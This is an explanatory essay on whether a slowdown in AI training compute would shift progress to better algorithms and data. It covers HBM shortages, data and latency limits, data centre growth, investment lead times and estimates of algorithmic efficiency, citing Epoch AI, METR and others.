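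Judging by prices, memory is the scarcest part in late 2026. The research firm TrendForce expects the price of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to rise 122% in 2027, from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit, according to Sean (2026) in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*. TSMC is considering a 20% price increase for packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Prices are an imperfect guide to scarcity, since a manufacturer can also respond to a shortage by making customers wait.

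HBM uses three to four times as many wafers as ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less memory for phones and computers. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* predicts that new factories from SK Hynix, Nvidia's main memory supplier, will not ease the shortage before late 2027. Le Comptoir du Hardware's *TSMC veut augmenter ses tarifs* (2026) warns that the shortage could last until at least 2030.

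### Data

Epoch AI estimated that the public web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, some 30 times the largest known training set of 2024. Much of it is of poor quality, but developers can train on the better part several times, and Epoch treated these two effects as cancelling out. Under the Chinchilla rule, 500 trillion tokens suit a model with 25 trillion parameters:

6 × (2.5 × 10¹³) × (5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP

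A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens, so web text alone would not be enough. Developers who train small models on extra text, as Meta did with Llama 3, would run out of text sooner.

Images and video could fill the gap. The internet has around 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and Epoch's central guess was that each image or second is worth 22 tokens of text. That adds 440 trillion tokens, which nearly doubles the supply and allows a run of about 2.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch wrote that images and video would allow runs ten times larger, but a tenfold increase would take about three times the data. Data is the most uncertain of the four constraints. An image could be worth anywhere from 2 to 290 tokens, and nobody knows how much pictures help a model to reason.

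Models can also write their own training text, known as synthetic data. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. Epoch estimated that writing enough good text for a new model would take about as much compute as training it. That would double the compute needed, a delay of only six months if training compute grows fourfold a year. But Epoch left synthetic data out of its range because the method was unproven at that scale and a model that trains too much on the output of other models can get worse.

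### Latency

Some steps in training have to happen one after another, and each takes a minimum amount of time. Epoch calls the resulting limit the latency wall. Chips can work on all the tokens in a batch at once, but they can't finish the next batch's calculations until they have the updated parameters from the last one. Larger batches mean fewer updates, but beyond a certain point, called the critical batch size, adding more tokens barely improves each update, so a developer can't speed up training indefinitely this way. Epoch's estimate assumes batches of 60 million tokens, reportedly the size used for GPT-4.

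Within each batch, the data must also pass through the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards. Each layer requires four matrix multiplications in each direction. On a single server with eight chips, one multiplication takes at least 13.7 microseconds, including 9.2 for the chips to exchange results. The eight multiplications for each layer therefore take about 110 microseconds, and Epoch allowed 120.

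Consider a model with 700 trillion parameters, which the Chinchilla rule pairs with 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens:

1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens ÷ 60 million per batch ≈ 233 million batches

9 months ÷ 233 million batches ≈ 0.1014 seconds per batch

0.1014 seconds ÷ 120 microseconds per layer ≈ 845 layers

Epoch assumed that the number of layers grows roughly with the cube root of the number of parameters, so a model of this size would have a little under 900 layers. That makes it about the largest model that anyone could train in nine months, and training it would take 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

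A real run of that size would need many servers working together on each multiplication. Communication between them raises the delay to about 400 microseconds per layer and lowers the limit to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP, but larger models can probably use larger batches, which would raise the limit again. Even the bottom of Epoch's final range is 15 times the projected run for 2030. If training compute grew fourfold a year, it would reach that level around 2032.

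### From data centres to training runs

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has grown about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. The largest site had the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026. The estimate is based on only ten data points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. Epoch expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027. It expected Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028.

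If Meta used all of Hyperion for one six-month training run with 8-bit arithmetic, at 40% of peak speed, it could do about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The fourfold trend requires only 1.3 × 10²⁸ in 2028. If the record for computing power at a single site then kept growing 3.3-fold a year, by spring 2029 one site would have the 16 million H100-equivalents needed for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The largest site is growing faster than chip output, so it takes a rising share of the world's chips. That share was about 3.4% in March 2026. At current growth rates it would be about 10% by March 2030, still well below the 26% that Epoch had assumed for one training run.

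Known training runs are much smaller than these data centres would allow. The largest as of mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. On the same assumptions, the largest data centre of May 2026 could do that much computation in ten days. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be about 400 times the size of Grok 4's, though companies may have done larger runs than Grok 4's without disclosing them.

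Companies need most of their chips for work other than training new models. In 2024 Epoch assumed that a developer would use 80% of its computing power for training, but a year later it found that training, experiments and inference each accounted for roughly a third of AI's power demand. Epoch's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity for inference is growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand at current prices is growing about tenfold. The demand figure rests on rough proxies, such as the number of tokens Google processes. If it is approximately right, a developer who reserves 16 million H100-equivalents for six months gives up a great deal of revenue from customers, on top of the cost of the chips.

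## Whether a hardware slowdown would shift progress to algorithms

Thompson and colleagues expected in 2020 that rising costs would push researchers towards more efficient methods. This shift could keep AI improving at close to its recent pace only if better methods account for much of past progress and researchers can keep finding them without ever more computing power. The evidence on both points is weaker than the evidence that growth in computing power will eventually slow.

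### When growth in computing power might slow

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth would slow because bigger projects take longer. The lead time, which runs from deciding to add computing capacity to being able to use it, rises by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in spending:

| What a developer has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
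| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Expand a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Investors don't know what AI will earn, so they prefer to increase spending in steps, checking the returns on each before funding the next. Longer lead times mean longer waits between steps. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025, and that figure was growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but Epoch's best guess was that lead times would delay it to around 2035. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases. Adding one year for each tenfold increase would therefore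 move the date only to about 2032, but Epoch let the delays accumulate, which is how it reached 2035.

Epoch gave several reasons why the delay might be smaller. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is typical. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and investors may learn to predict returns without waiting for a product. Lead times might rise by only four months per tenfold increase. Finally, the argument applies to a company's total computing power, so training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of that total.

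The slowdown had not begun by 2026. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Meta's Hyperion site, expected in late 2029 or 2030 under the lead-time argument, is now due to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. But the longest lead times, for new chip factories, only start to matter at around $300 billion, so the main test of the argument is still to come.

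The leading developers will also run out of other people's chips to take over. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had 20–30% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI's has been growing about fourfold a year, while chip output grows 2.5-fold. If all three companies grew at OpenAI's rate from a combined 25%, their share after three years would be

25% × (4 ÷ 2.5)³ ≈ 102%

They would therefore need all of the world's AI computing power by about the end of 2028. That total roughly tripled in 2025, growing faster than chip output, and if it kept growing at that rate they would reach the limit around the end of 2030 instead. In practice they would reach it earlier, because Google and Meta own about a third of the total and use much of it themselves.

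After that, the leading developers could grow only as fast as the industry. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth would then require the industry's spending on chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Three doublings would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, about 7 or 8% of today's world output. If spending then levelled off, computing power would still grow for years, because each year's purchases would add to the stock of chips.

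### How fast methods and data improve

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining 1,324 scores from 38 tests. It then assumes that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b represents the quality of a model's algorithms and data. Within a family of models built the same way, b stays constant, so comparing large and small members gives k. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given level of capability fell each year by a factor of

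e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This figure is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family alone implies a factor of 4, the Llama 3.1 family implies a factor of 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

On the same scale, the best models improved by 0.55 a year. If training compute had stayed constant and b had still risen as fast as it did, they would have improved by about 0.3 a year. On these estimates, a complete halt in compute growth would slow progress by almost half, provided that the halt did not also slow the search for better methods.

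Other estimates are higher. Epoch AI's review of the literature gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. It measures how quickly later developers match an existing model with less compute. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the paper objected that the result depends heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so others could match these models with much less. Fast catch-up helps smaller developers, but it is weak evidence of how far the leaders could get with better methods alone.

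All these estimates infer efficiency from models that companies happened to release. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran an experiment instead. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer model designs by 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they come to about

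12.0 × 3.7 ≈ 44

Over six years that is only 1.9-fold a year, while a sixfold annual gain would have compounded to about 47,000-fold. Part of the gap must exist because the experiment left out companies' unpublished methods and the later stages of training that teach a model to reason and follow instructions. The experiment's small scale also affects the result. Patel and Han think the main value of new designs was to make very large training runs possible, which a small experiment can't measure. They also think careful selection of data may help large models less, because a large model has room to learn from mediocre text too.

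If most of the gains do come from data, "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for them, and they may be harder to sustain because developers can filter the same web pages only so many times. After that, further gains would depend on synthetic data, which Patel and Han did not test.

### Claude models below the trend

Epoch's 2024 projection implies that the largest training runs of 2026 would use about

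5 × 10²⁵ × 4² = 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Kaplan's figure of under 10²⁶ for most of that year's Claude models is less than an eighth of that. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish said that some of those models advanced the state of the art and that many used far less compute. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities.

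This is the best evidence so far that a developer can stay at the frontier without following the compute trend, but it isn't conclusive. The trend describes the largest training runs, and Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment on backslashN's post that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers can also train a smaller model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation, and the usual way of counting compute excludes what was used for the larger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI.

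Nor does the figure cover the experiments that produced the better methods. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

OpenAI has published its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the loss barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the large improvement in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Either more compute or better methods could explain the faster fall. OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby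 Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

A new method can save the same proportion of compute at every model size, or a larger proportion as models grow. If the second kind of method dominates, part of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress comes from growth in compute.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with its predecessor, the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor level of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. At the scale of 2017's leading models, it needed about 77 times as much. Other changes, such as switching to a newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters), saved the same proportion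 of compute at every scale they tested.

In the same comparison, Epoch AI puts the transformer's advantage at 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Between those points, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the advantage by about 2.6. If that relationship held and compute grew fourfold a year, the advantage would grow 1.8-fold a year without any new inventions, but it would stop growing if compute stopped growing.

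Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the combined gain from the changes studied exceeds 20,000-fold, and most of it comes from the transformer and the Chinchilla rule. But the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and stayed below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, so the result depends on extrapolating across at least five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also took the contribution of better data from other studies instead of measuring it.

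A forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* uses public results to argue for larger gains from other sources. Three families of models, each built to a fixed recipe, show a more than tenfold compute saving on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, without distillation or synthetic data. The comment credits one recent optimiser, Muon, with a twofold saving on its own. Epoch AI also observes that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than gains from scale do, and the Claude figures are consistent with this.

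### The compute that research uses

Researchers need computing power to find better methods as well as to apply them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, and estimates the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. For the rest, the compute used grew 2.5-fold a year.

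The amounts of compute were still small. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100s. The transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. If the trends continue to 2028, a typical innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. OpenAI already had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A hardware slowdown would therefore leave a large company with plenty of computing power for experiments like these.

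Published papers, however, leave out failed experiments and most of the later tests of whether an idea still helps in a large model. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, says many ideas stop helping at that scale. The transformer took little computing power to invent, but according to Gundlach's results, most of its benefit came later, when developers trained much larger models.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what a slowdown would do to progress as a whole. They measure progress by the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes successfully half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that this doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. With their estimates filled in, the model is roughly

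growth in time horizon = 0.45 × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

growth in algorithmic efficiency = 0.95 × growth in research compute

where growth means the rate of increase of the logarithm. The second line holds because the model assumes that ideas get harder to find and that experiments limit progress more than researchers' time does. If training and research compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate halves the growth of the time horizon. With constant research compute, algorithms would still improve, but by a smaller and smaller percentage each year.

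Whitfill and his co-authors applied this to OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. It would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than on the simple trend. If returns to compute diminish at larger scales, even 50% reliability on week-long tasks would come seven years later than on that trend, instead of two.

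The first equation was tested by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The second equation has much weaker support. Compute and time horizons both grew steadily between 2019 and 2025, so data from those years can't show how a slowdown in one would affect the other.

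A more recent post, *METR Time Horizons*, puts the growth of time horizons at tenfold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold on the earlier trend. Under the model, the growth of compute should have sped up about as much, but OpenAI's total computing power grew only about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Developers may have moved compute into reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which an AI system practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The post suggests that this shift could probably drive progress for little more than another year.

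The model assumes that researchers' time hardly matters. This is its most disputable assumption, because AI systems now do some of the research. Whitfill and colleagues also give a version that includes human labour, in which halving compute growth lowers the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. In that version, if compute had been growing 3.3-fold a year and its growth rate halved, research labour would have to grow about 5.5-fold a year to make up the difference. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year, so hiring could not close the gap, though AI agents might.

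How much they already contribute is hard to establish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that research there had sped up over the past year, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, who puts the share below half. Tadepalli's reasoning is that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more computing power, which speeds up research in its own right. In the model Tadepalli uses,

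research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling both research labour and research compute doubles the pace of progress. With research compute held constant, doubling the pace would take 2^(1/0.55) ≈ 3.5 times as much labour. If AI agents supplied that labour, they would need chips to run on, leaving fewer for experiments and training.
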